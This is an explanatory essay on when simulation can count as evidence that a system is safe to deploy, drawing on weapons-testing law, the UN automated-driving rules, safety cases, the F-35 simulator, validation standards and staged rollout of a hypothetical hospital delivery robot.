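Section 4171 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code sets an unusually clear limit on what simulation can prove. It applies to major weapon systems, certain major parts of weapons programmes, and elements of the ballistic missile defence system. The Department of Defense may produce these only at a low initial rate until it has completed an initial operational test. Under subsection (h), an assessment does not count as this test if it is "based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of requirements, design specifications or other information in programme documents.

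The word "exclusively" leaves simulation a large role. A test team may combine thousands of simulated engagements with a few firings in the field, and subsection (h) sets no minimum share for the field work. The safeguard against a token field test is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior official who must approve the test plan in writing. The Director must then report on whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make its final decision to increase production until the defence committees in Congress have the report. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would operate or support the system in combat.

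The law restricts production but does not ban early use. If the department decides to use a system in operations before the production decision, the Director must report as soon as practicable. This requirement does not cover smaller programmes or civilian products. Subsection (h) clearly covers the design documents in a repository, but automated software tests are harder to classify. They would still not qualify as operational testing, because a separate section of the same title defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions.

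*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel report, "strongly endorses" the rule. Engineers usually build simulations before anyone has much experience operating the new system, so they base them on laboratory tests and similar older systems. Such simulations often cannot reveal failures that arise only in operation.

The panel illustrated the difference between the laboratory and the field with the command launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile.

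| Test | Handling by troops | Average hours between mission failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability qualification I | None | 63 |
| Reliability qualification II | None | 482 |
| Reliability growth | None | 189 |
| Preproduction qualification | None | 89 |
| Dirty battlefield | Limited | 78 |
| Force development | Limited | 50 |
| Initial operational test | Typical | 32 |

The unit failed about 15 times as often in the operational test as in its best laboratory test, so relying on the laboratory figure of 482 hours between failures would have been badly misleading. Troop handling cannot explain the whole difference, because results also varied almost eightfold among the four tests without troops. But two of the three lowest figures come from tests with troops, and the lowest comes from the test with typical handling.

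The panel considered simulation suitable where users' actions hardly affect the result, such as when estimating how quickly a crew can unload a cargo plane. It also advised comparing costs carefully, since a few more field trials may provide more information than many simulated ones.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum voted on two identical sets of rules under separate treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

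The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The Secretary-General notified member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country has to start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country may also decide that it cannot adopt them and tell the forum why.

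UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to present a safety case that brings together their evidence, including results from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. They will also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, a device in each vehicle that records safety data, and continuous monitoring after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

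The draft rules contain relatively few fixed tests. At a March meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving similarly require manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

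Assessors will consider the three kinds of testing together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation as requiring their combined coverage to be enough to support the claims in the safety case. Coverage here means how well the tests represent the situations a vehicle will meet, not how many lines of code they run. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it benefits if manufacturers take the requirement seriously.

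This flexibility makes sense because no fixed list of tests could represent every road, but it leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. If one country's assessors accept a weak safety case, mutual recognition could let the vehicle into many others. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but did not consider them "the definitive validation of this technology".

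### A safety case for the hospital robot

The robot's maker could begin its safety case with the overall claim that the robot is acceptably safe for carrying medicines and blood samples on agreed routes in this hospital, at up to one metre per second and with a load of up to 25 kilograms. Six narrower claims would support this claim.

| Claim | Support from simulated deliveries | Support from the repository | Other evidence needed |
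|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The maker has identified the important hazards | Some, when a run reveals a new hazard | A record of the analysis | Observation of the wards; advice from nurses and porters |
| 2. The safety requirements control these hazards | Some, in the situations modelled | Little | Expert review; supervised trials with staff |
| 3. The software meets the requirements | Strong, for the situations modelled | Strong for ordinary code, weak for the network that detects people | Tests of the network on images from the wards |
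| 4. The complete robot meets them in real corridors | Limited by the false clearance risk | Almost none | Braking tests; paired trials |
| 5. The installed robot matches the assessed one and stays within its limits | None | The identity of the approved version | Inspection of the machine, its settings and its routes |
| 6. Staff and maker can deal with failures | Little | The text of the procedures | Training, drills and a working system for reporting faults |

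The overall claim depends on all six claims. The robot that stopped in front of a running bed satisfied claim 3, because its software met the requirement. But claim 2 was false, and further evidence for claim 3 could not have made up for that.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 × 5% = 30%, so confidence in the whole case might be only 70%. If the maker runs a million more simulations and raises confidence in claim 3 to 99.9%, that figure rises only to 74.9%. The maker would do better to work on the claims its simulator cannot support.

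For such a case to be useful, Jackson says, an independent assessor should be able to check it with much less effort than the developer spent writing it. The National Research Council suggests that checking should cost at most a tenth as much as writing. The case should also state every assumption it does not justify, so that someone can take responsibility for it. For instance, if the robot's maker assumes that the hospital will keep its floors dry, the hospital needs to know. Finally, the conclusions must follow from the evidence. Jackson's counterexample is a developer who claims that a procedure is fully correct after testing only some of its inputs.

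### Do the prescribed practices make products safer?

Standards such as DO-178C rest largely on the belief that careful development produces safer software. The National Research Council accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the connection too weak to count as evidence of dependability. In a factory, a sample of identical parts provides information about the rest, but software developers rarely make the same product twice. Even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program.

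Jackson adds that regulators may require expensive work without knowing whether it helps. He writes that the coverage criterion for the most critical aviation software, already in the earlier DO-178B, is extremely costly, and that studies had yet to confirm its benefits. He also describes a radiotherapy machine in Panama whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001, although the machine had US regulatory certification.

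The Panama accident shows that certification can fail, but not how often it does. Knowing whether products developed under stricter standards have fewer accidents would be more useful. McDermid thinks it isn't feasible to find this out, because safety also depends on engineers' skills, management and tools, and companies interpret the same standard differently. So although commercial aviation's good safety record is encouraging, it doesn't show how much DO-178C contributed.

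McDermid suggests another test for standards. A good standard should reduce uncertainty about whether the requirements are right and whether the software meets them, and its higher levels should do this more than its lower ones. Researchers could start by having experts examine a standard on paper, then run experiments with students, and eventually use data from companies. He suspects at least one railway standard would fail. This test would be weaker than counting accidents, but researchers could actually carry it out.

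Jackson and the National Research Council prefer direct evidence about each product, organised into a case. This approach avoids assuming that a prescribed practice works, but it still depends on the people who write and review the case, and their work can also become a formality.

### Safety cases that become paperwork

The best-known warning about flawed safety cases comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and others had reviewed it, only a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and said it had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

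Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that. BAE Systems handed over its work without making clear to its customer that about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified". A large document can make such gaps harder to see.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the main risks, and having people who know the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion. An assessor can also look for reasons why a claim might be false before reading the evidence for it. For the robot, someone could spend a day on the ward looking for a hazard missing from the maker's list. Finding one would show that claim 1 was wrong.

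These remedies are sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much they reduce accidents. The criticism applies most strongly to safety cases that nobody seriously challenges. The gaps in the Nimrod safety case were recorded in its own documents, and a reader who checked the status of each hazard could have found them.

### Why a certified robot may still not be ready for a hospital

Even a certificate based on an excellent safety case depends on assumptions about where and how people will use the product. The National Research Council describes an emergency patient connected to a dozen or more devices that different companies designed separately. One device may control breathing and another blood pressure, and each affects the other through the patient's body. Staff must also use different controls and displays. Each device could have a valid certificate even if nobody had assessed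 the combination.

A product can also become more critical after it enters service. Suppose the robot was certified on the assumption that a breakdown is safe as long as the robot stops without hitting anyone. At first, porters can easily take over. After a year of reliable service, the hospital assigns fewer porters to the night shift, so a breakdown now delays urgent medicine. The robot has not changed and its certificate is still valid, but the assumption that stopping is safe no longer holds.

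Jackson recounts a real case of such dependence, in which a Chicago hospital lost its entire pharmacy database one night and staff could reconstruct patients' medication records only by collecting paper printouts from the nurses' stations. Before the robot starts work, a readiness review at its hospital would need to establish how long each ward can wait for a delivery and who will carry the medicine if the robot stops overnight.

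## When can simulation count as evidence, and for how much?

Simulation is often the only evidence available about conditions that hospitals cannot test directly. Some tests would be too dangerous, such as pushing a patient into the robot's path to see if it brakes, or cutting the power during visiting hours to see where the robots stop. Some conditions are too rare to wait for, and other tests would cost too much, such as a trial in every hospital that might buy the robot.

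Simulation also helps engineers choose their physical tests. On the Californian track, the car came too close to the dummy far more often in scenarios it had failed in simulation than in those it had passed. A team with time for only a few runs should therefore start with the simulated failures. This use requires little trust in the simulator, because the physical test shows whether the failure was real.

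Comparing two versions of a program requires more trust in the simulator, but less than predicting how well either will work. A simulator whose floors are too grippy may still correctly show that the new version brakes earlier than the old one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that simulators rank robot control programs in much the same order as real trials do, but says that simulated results alone cannot support rigorous statistical claims about real performance.

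The most demanding use is to let simulation replace physical tests in the decision to put a system into service.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

US law does not allow the initial operational test of a major weapon system to consist only of simulation. The F-35 fighter still needed simulation to complete its test, because it had to face modern air defences in realistic numbers, which the military's open-air ranges could not provide. According to the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Joint Simulation Environment added more modern types of threat, in greater densities and with capabilities unavailable on the ranges. Pilots flew 64 missions in it, completing the final 42% of the required mission trials.

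Before the missions could count, the simulator needed accreditation, a formal decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) helped the Navy compare the simulator with data from live flights. Its analysts examined individual aircraft systems and sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture. They reported discrepancies to the team preparing the accreditation review.

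This work took years longer than planned. According to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*, the 64 missions were due to finish in September 2020. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from its fiscal year 2022 report, gave a new estimate of late August 2023 and warned that this date could also slip if engineers found more deficiencies or validation took longer. The last mission took place on 21 September 2023, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force test centre that finalised the accreditation.

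DOT&E reported that the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements when the missions began. The programme planned to correct them before and during tests of the next version of the aircraft. The number alone doesn't show how much the deficiencies mattered, since one badly modelled radar could distort the results more than dozens of display faults.

DOT&E published its report on the operational test in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month. By then the decision had lost much of its practical importance, because manufacturers had already built more than 900 F-35s while the aircraft was still formally in initial testing (Breaking Defense, 2023).

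The case shows that simulation can supply much of the evidence for a very serious decision, but a credible simulator may take a long time to build. Even the validation left one doubt, because the testers could not compare the simulated battles with real ones. They needed the simulator because they could not stage dense modern air defences in the real world. Instead, they could check the parts against live flights and then argue that the parts would behave the same way together. That was probably the best method available, but it provides weaker support than a direct comparison would.

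### Comparing simulated and measured values

"The simulator matches reality" can mean anything from a similar-looking video to agreement within a millimetre. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives a more exact method of comparison in V&V 20, its 2009 standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. The standard's arithmetic works for any quantity that engineers can both simulate and measure.

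They first subtract the measured value, D, from the simulated value, S:

E = S − D

The difference, E, includes the simulator's modelling error, but other errors affect it too. The computer approximates the equations, the engineers may enter slightly wrong values for things like friction, and the measurement is imperfect. The standard combines these three uncertainties into one:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

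u_num is the uncertainty from numerical approximation, u_input is the uncertainty from the input values, and u_D is the uncertainty of the measurement. The modelling error probably lies between E − 2u_val and E + 2u_val. The factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. The formula is valid only if the three sources of error are independent.

Suppose the hospital robot stops in 50 centimetres in simulation but needs 62 centimetres on a real floor, so E is −12 centimetres. If the three uncertainties are 1, 4 and 2 centimetres, u_val is the square root of 21, or about 4.6 centimetres. The modelling error is therefore between about −21 and −3 centimetres. The simulated robot stops in too short a distance, and the maker can correct the braking model or add a margin.

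Now suppose someone measured the real stop by eye, with an uncertainty of 15 centimetres. Then u_val rises to about 15.6 centimetres, and the modelling error could be anywhere from −43 to +19 centimetres. The maker could truthfully report that the simulation agrees with the measurement within the uncertainty, but only because the measurement was so poor. Reviewers should therefore ask for the size of the uncertainty as well as the verdict. The maker should also decide before the comparison how large an error it can accept, since the formula does not supply a limit.

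Engineers can also adjust a simulator to match a measurement. If they change the simulated friction until the robot stops in 62 centimetres, they have calibrated the model, which is useful and often necessary. But they can no longer use that measurement as an independent test. For that, they need to predict a stop they did not use for the adjustment, perhaps with a heavier load, and then measure it.

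### How much scrutiny a simulation needs

A braking model accurate to 10 centimetres may be good enough for one decision but dangerous for another. ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, therefore starts with the decision. The developer states the question, describes exactly how the model will help answer it, and assesses the model's risk.

That risk has two parts. Influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The maker of the hospital robot might assess four uses of its simulator as follows.

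| Use of the simulator | Influence on the decision | Consequence of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which corridor junctions to try first on the ward | Low | Lost time |
| Estimating how many robots the hospital should buy | High | Mostly financial |
| Checking a braking distance that engineers have already measured | Low | Possible injury |
| Setting the braking distance for ramps without any ramp tests | High | Possible injury |

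The last use needs by far the most evidence. If the maker can't produce that evidence, it can reduce the simulator's influence by running some braking tests on a ramp, and may not have to improve the simulator.

The US Food and Drug Administration built on this approach in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models in medical device submissions. The guidance treats calibration results separately from comparisons of the model with independent tests. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but excludes stand-alone machine learning models. By analogy, the approach would suit the robot's braking model better than a neural network that generates video of imaginary corridors.

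NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, has engineers grade several factors separately, including validation, input data quality, how sensitive the results are to changes, and the model's record in earlier use. Anyone presenting results to a decision-maker must also report the uncertainty and disclose problems such as broken assumptions or use outside the model's limits. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for simulating attacks on connected equipment, points out that V&V 40 and the NASA standard both tie a model's credibility to its intended use.

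For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers use simulation in the approval process if they show that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. It names five properties:

- capability, meaning what the tools can simulate and the risks of relying on them
- accuracy, meaning how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness, meaning how sound their data and algorithms are
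- usability, which includes the training and experience that users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning how well they suit this vehicle and the conditions it will drive in

Usability is easy to overlook. A good simulator can produce nonsense if its user chooses the wrong tyre model, and a comparison by the simulator's own developers would not reveal that risk.

These documents make engineers state what they rely on and why, so that someone else can disagree with a particular step. None of them provides a way to convert a simulator's credibility into a probability that its answer is right, and how much evidence is enough is still a matter of judgement.

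### Why validation in one set of conditions does not carry to others

V&V 20 applies to the conditions in which the engineers compared the simulation with test results, and leaves conclusions about other conditions to engineering judgement. If the robot's braking model is accurate with loads of 10 and 20 kilograms on a dry, level floor, it is probably accurate with 15 kilograms too. Those tests don't show whether the model is accurate on a wet floor, where a film of water changes how the wheels grip.

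In a well-known example, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which had been calibrated on much smaller projectiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of those projectiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because they knew the program tended to overestimate. They had learned that from small projectiles and had no good reason to assume it held for such a large one. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The disaster was one of NASA's reasons for writing its simulation standard.

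Validation also applies only to the quantities that engineers compared with measurements. *AI Sandboxes* gives the example of a robot gripping an object. A simulation may show the grip convincingly, but the contact force must be compared with measurements separately. Similarly, a hospital robot's simulator could predict stopping distances well and still be wrong about how hard the robot presses against a person's leg when it fails to stop in time.

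The same problem arises between sites. *AI Sandboxes* also describes a program that detects attacks on a water treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. The results are good evidence about that testbed, but another water plant has a different layout and different ways for attackers to get in. Similarly, the robot may encounter different lifts in a second hospital, even if the corridors are the same.

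Validation can also expire. DOT&E warned that engineers would have to keep updating the validated F-35 simulator as the aircraft gained new capabilities. The hospital robot's simulator would need the same upkeep after software updates.

Simulation is therefore hardest to validate where it is most useful, in conditions too dangerous or expensive to create. Engineers can reduce the difficulty by testing as close to those conditions as they can. The robot's maker might measure stops at several speeds, on increasingly wet floors, and check that the simulator's error does not grow as speed and wetness increase. A steady error would be some reason to trust predictions slightly beyond the tested range, but not far beyond it.

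### The weakest-link rule

A developer usually has strong evidence of some kinds and poor evidence of others, and has to decide what they support together. *AI Sandboxes* proposes a simple rule. It describes 15 kinds of evidence, such as how realistic the simulated sensors are, how accurately the test reproduces timing, and whether anyone has compared the results with reality. A reviewer grades each kind as strong, moderate, weak or absent in relation to a particular claim, and treats evidence that is too unclear to grade as absent. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it needs:

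limit on the claim = lowest grade among the necessary kinds of evidence

A kind of evidence is necessary if its failure alone would defeat the argument. The developer has to use the hazards to work out which kinds are necessary, and cannot drop one because its grade is inconvenient.

Suppose the robot's maker claims that the robot is safe to work among patients. A reviewer might grade its evidence like this.

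| Kind of evidence | What the maker has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Control over scenarios | A simulator that can vary people, beds and obstacles | Strong |
| Repeatability | Saved versions and settings for every run | Strong |
| Sensors and surroundings | Some comparisons with camera images from the ward | Moderate |
| Comparison with reality | 100 paired trials on ordinary deliveries | Moderate |
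| Timing | Simulations on fast office computers only | Weak |
| Faults and attacks | A few simulated sensor failures | Weak |

The limit is weak, and another million simulated deliveries would not change it because they would not improve either weak grade. Measuring delays on the robot's own computer could raise the timing grade to moderate, but the limit would remain weak until the maker also tested more faults. The rule's main practical benefit is that it directs money away from the evidence that is easiest to collect.

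*AI Sandboxes* applies the rule to a robot arm that works beside people. The arm's control program succeeds at most tasks in simulation, and paired trials suggest that the simulator ranks such programs correctly on ordinary tasks. The paper still grades the claim that the arm is safe around people as weak, because nobody has validated the contact forces or the delay between sensing and movement, or tested enough faults and deliberate attacks. It also grades whole families of test environments against the real uses they are meant to support. No family gets a strong grade for realistic sensing, realistic machinery or evidence that its results carry over to reality. These grades are the authors' informed opinion, based on published sources.

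The rule may discard useful evidence. A robot with one weak grade gets the same limit as a robot with six, although most hospitals would reasonably prefer the first. *AI Sandboxes* partly addresses this by keeping the full list of grades next to the limit. It also lets developers make narrower claims. The evidence about the robot arm can strongly support a comparison of two programs on ordinary tasks, even though it is weak evidence about the safety of people nearby. The hospital robot's maker could likewise claim, without any evidence about real delays, that its software handles the simulated deliveries.

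A developer can also change the design so that the claim needs different evidence. If a separate bumper circuit cuts the motors, a claim about limiting collision force may depend on the bumper, the circuit and the brakes instead of the camera. These are much easier to test. The claim still depends on the camera if the circuit relies on it in any way.

The rule works less well when two pieces of evidence can replace each other. Suppose the maker has a poor simulation of braking and excellent braking tests on the ward. A reviewer who listed both as necessary would grade the claim weak because of the simulation, although the tests alone would have been enough. The rule doesn't help the reviewer notice that the claim needs only one of them.

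The rule can also be too generous. If a claim depends on six kinds of evidence and each leaves moderate doubt, the total doubt may be much larger than the doubt from any one of them, as with the six claims in the robot's safety case. The rule would still give a limit of moderate. *AI Sandboxes* acknowledges that the limit is not a probability of safety and that strong grades throughout would not prove a claim.

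The rule is therefore most useful for rejecting claims of proof, such as a company's claim that 10,000 simulated deliveries prove its robot is safe on a ward. It also helps identify which measurement to make next. A hospital choosing between two robots, or estimating how often one will fail, should look at the evidence itself.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Paired trials can reveal false clearances, and they can also help correct the average result of a large set of simulations. Badithela and colleagues make this correction with SureSim, which applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

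The team draws a large number of situations at random from those the robot will meet and simulates all of them. It then picks a few at random, runs them on the real robot, and calculates how far the simulator was off:

corrected average = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose the hospital robot gets a score between 0 and 1 for how smoothly it completes each delivery, and it averages 0.95 over 1,000 simulated deliveries. The maker repeats 60 of these on the ward, where the scores average 0.06 lower than in the same 60 simulations. Subtracting this difference from 0.95 gives a corrected average of 0.89.

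A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount does no harm, because the error can be measured and corrected. If every real score were exactly 0.06 lower than the simulated score, 60 trials would be more than enough to measure the difference. The correction becomes uncertain when the difference varies widely from one delivery to the next, so the gain from simulation depends on how well the simulator predicts which deliveries go well and which go badly.

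Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. The arm's control program had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato, and the team wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They scored each attempt from 0, for no grasp, to 1, for complete success. Each paired trial used one object and averaged five real attempts. With 60 trials and no simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulations narrowed it by about 14%, to 0.16. The team would have needed roughly 80 objects instead of 60 to get the same precision from real trials alone.

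That is a modest gain for so many simulations. Running more would have added little, because the correction comes from 60 real trials and its uncertainty remains even if the team knows the simulated average precisely. In an experiment with a more general control program, the benefit levelled off after about 500 additional simulations, which reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%.

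In another experiment, the method gave no benefit. The team placed the objects only where the arm usually succeeded, and the correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05. The simulator could distinguish easy positions from hard ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, the difference between them varies less than the real scores do only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, this form of correction adds more uncertainty than it removes. The correlations in the two successful experiments were 0.72 and 0.59.

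This is discouraging for safety because a robot that is nearly ready should succeed almost every time, which leaves few failures for the simulator to predict. If the robot passes all 100 paired trials in both simulation and reality, the measured correction is zero, but a false clearance could still occur in the next trial. The method cannot support a stronger claim than the 100 real trials allow. It is better suited to estimating average performance, such as how often the robot arrives on time, than the risk of rare injuries.

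The method's guarantee does not require an accurate simulator. A poor simulator makes the interval wider, but the interval still contains the true average at the stated rate. Some alternatives lack this protection. In the team's tests, an older technique called control variates sometimes produced narrower intervals, but they seemed to miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew.

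The guarantee holds only if the situations are independent random draws from the conditions that matter, the team randomly chooses which ones to pair, and the scores have known upper and lower limits. Random choice is easy to get wrong. If the robot's maker pairs only the deliveries that are convenient to repeat, such as those on quiet afternoons, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the first condition. They had digital copies of about 120 real objects, but they took their additional simulated objects from a separate digital collection, after removing those with no real counterpart. The extra simulations were therefore not random draws from the same population as the real trials. The team explains that no large collection of matched real and digital objects exists yet. A hospital might do better by recording every delivery request for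 a month and drawing both its real and simulated trials from that list.

Exact pairing is a problem in many fields. *X4Val* (2026) notes that engineers often cannot recreate the exact starting conditions of a real trial in simulation, or the reverse, and proposes training a neural network to use unpaired data. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use the mathematics of betting to make the estimate instead of correcting the simulator's bias. This research is developing quickly, and a hospital would be wise to have a statistician check the assumptions of any such method before relying on it.

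### Reporting simulation results with their limits

Even a well-validated simulation can mislead if the report leaves out where the simulation applies. SEAL-DT, an October 2026 paper on digital twins, is a good example of more careful reporting. Digital twins are computer models linked to particular equipment or processes. Varlamis and colleagues simulated five security problems, including a compromised hospital patient monitor and false messages to a traffic signal. All 52 scenario variations behaved as intended, and all 114 software tests passed.

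They use a scale that runs from planned work, through internal validation and calibration against outside data, to deployment. They place their own results at internal validation, which means the models behaved as specified under invented conditions. They state that the results do not establish operational safety, legal compliance or realistic industrial behaviour.

A single headline figure would have been misleading for the traffic signal, where an attacker sends forged requests to change the lights and a detection program tries to spot them.

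| Conditions | Share of attack messages detected |
|---|---|
| Standard run with 3 attack messages | 100% |
| Flood of 50 attack messages | 6% |
| Average of 100 runs with varied conditions | 28% |

In the flood, the system's queue overflowed and 47 messages never reached the detector. A company that published only the standard run could have advertised perfect detection. No forged message changed the lights in these runs, because a separate safety check blocked every request that lacked valid authority. The design therefore tolerated a detector that missed most attacks, which is a more useful finding than the detector's perfect score in the standard run.

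The hospital scenario needs a more cautious reading. The patient monitor starts sending data to an unknown destination, and the security software requests its disconnection. A safety rule blocks the request because the patient has no backup monitor. Monitoring continued without interruption in all 100 varied runs, but the programmers had written the rule to guarantee that. The runs confirm that the software follows its rule but cannot show whether the rule is right for real patients. Varlamis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about clinical safety.

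The abstract mentions normal and adverse conditions but omits all the detection rates, including the 6% and the 28%. The team also has not yet arranged an independent run of the traffic-signal software on another platform.

The most practical idea in SEAL-DT is a register of assumptions. Each entry gives the value used in the simulation, the results that depend on it, the person or group responsible for it, and what should replace it. For the hospital robot, one entry might state that floors are dry, list the braking results that depend on this, name the hospital's cleaning manager as the person responsible, and give braking tests on wet floors as the replacement. Anyone reading a report of 10,000 successful deliveries could then check that entry to see whether the tests had been done.

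## How does evidence from service complete the case for readiness?

If a register of assumptions lists dry floors, someone can wet a floor and test the robot on it. Other conditions arise only once the robot is at work. Nurses may learn that it always stops for people and begin to step out in front of it. Porters may wedge a fire door open to let it through. People form such habits in response to the robot, so anyone building a simulation beforehand can only guess at them.

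Service also shows how the system is actually used and provides enough runs to reveal uncommon failures. But it exposes patients to the robot before the evidence is complete. Staged deployment, which CrowdStrike adopted for its updates after the 2024 outage, limits this exposure if developers expand the deployment only when the results so far are good enough.

### A staged plan for the hospital robot

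In the first stage, known as shadow running, the software controls nothing. A porter makes real deliveries with a trolley that carries the robot's cameras and computer, and the software records when it would have braked or turned. The booking agent can likewise draft bookings that nobody sends. Shadow running is nearly harmless, but it tests only the software's first decision in each encounter, because if the software would have braked and the porter walked on, what happens next depends on the porter's choice.

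Next, the robot drives itself while an attendant walks beside it with a stop button. It then works alone on two wards during office hours, and finally on all its routes, day and night. The delivery numbers in the plan below are invented, but the limits in the last column follow from the 3/n bound. An event is dangerous if the robot touches a person, blocks an emergency team or takes medicine to the wrong ward, or if the attendant has to step in to prevent one of these.

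| Stage | Deliveries | What the team measures | What stops the expansion | Who decides to continue | Limit on dangerous events if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 1,000 | People the software missed; needless braking | One missed person within braking distance | The maker's safety engineer and an outside assessor | None, because the robot did not act |
| Attendant beside the robot | 300, over 15 days | Interventions, stopping distances, requests for help | One dangerous event, or 12 requests for help | The hospital's safety committee | 1% |
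| One robot, two wards, weekday office hours | 3,000, over 12 weeks | Near misses, blocked corridors, complaints | One dangerous event | The committee, after hearing from ward staff | 0.1% |
| All agreed routes, day and night | 30,000, over 150 days | The same, by ward and hour; response to breakdowns | One dangerous event, which brings the attendant back | The committee, every month | 0.01% |

The stopping rule does more to limit harm than the bound does. After 300 clean deliveries with an attendant, the robot could still cause a dangerous event on 1 delivery in 100. At that rate, the next 3,000 deliveries would include about 30 such events. Because the plan stops at the first, there would probably be only one, after about 100 deliveries on average. This protection weakens if the hospital starts with fifty robots, since several could fail before anyone stops them.

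Less serious problems need a rule that tolerates a few. Suppose the hospital accepts that the robot will need someone's help on 2% of deliveries, or about six times in 300. A robot that meets this standard would need help twelve or more times in 300 deliveries only about one time in fifty, so twelve requests are a good reason to stop and investigate.

The committee also has to prevent the maker from repeating a stage until the robot passes by chance. A robot that has a dangerous event in 1% of deliveries has about a 5% chance of completing 300 deliveries without one. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such run rises to about 40%. The maker should have to find and fix the cause of each failure before trying again, and the committee should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

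The attendant should return for the first deliveries on each new ward and shift. Any nurse should be able to stop the robot immediately, and nobody who loses money from a delay should have the final say on restarting it.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Driverless cars are the fullest public example of staged service. Some systems should fail safety tests long before they reach a public road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

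Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, increased its driverless mileage gradually. Its cars drove about 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In Los Angeles, the total rose from 140,000 miles in 2023 to about 5 million in 2024.

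*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's approach to these decisions. Each decision covers a specific configuration of the driving system and a specific deployment, so Waymo makes a new one when it wants to use new software, enlarge the service area or remove the trained operator from the car. The test is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the people deciding must weigh the results of all the company's methods together. Removing the operator raises other questions, such as how the car will reach safety after a system failure if nobody inside can take over.

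Simulation supplies one of those results. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers collect scenarios that suit the planned service area and run the candidate software through each one in software-in-the-loop tests. They score every run for collisions and serious injuries, then compare the combined scores with acceptance criteria set in advance. Waymo may change the area or size of the service after comparing the outcome with those of the other methods. For collision avoidance, Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. This standard is stricter than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

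Waymo makes its own release decisions. It says its safety case includes an independent analysis of the process, and federal regulators can investigate and seek a recall once the cars are on the road. The company uses its crash record as a later check on these decisions, not to define what is safe enough.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human driving

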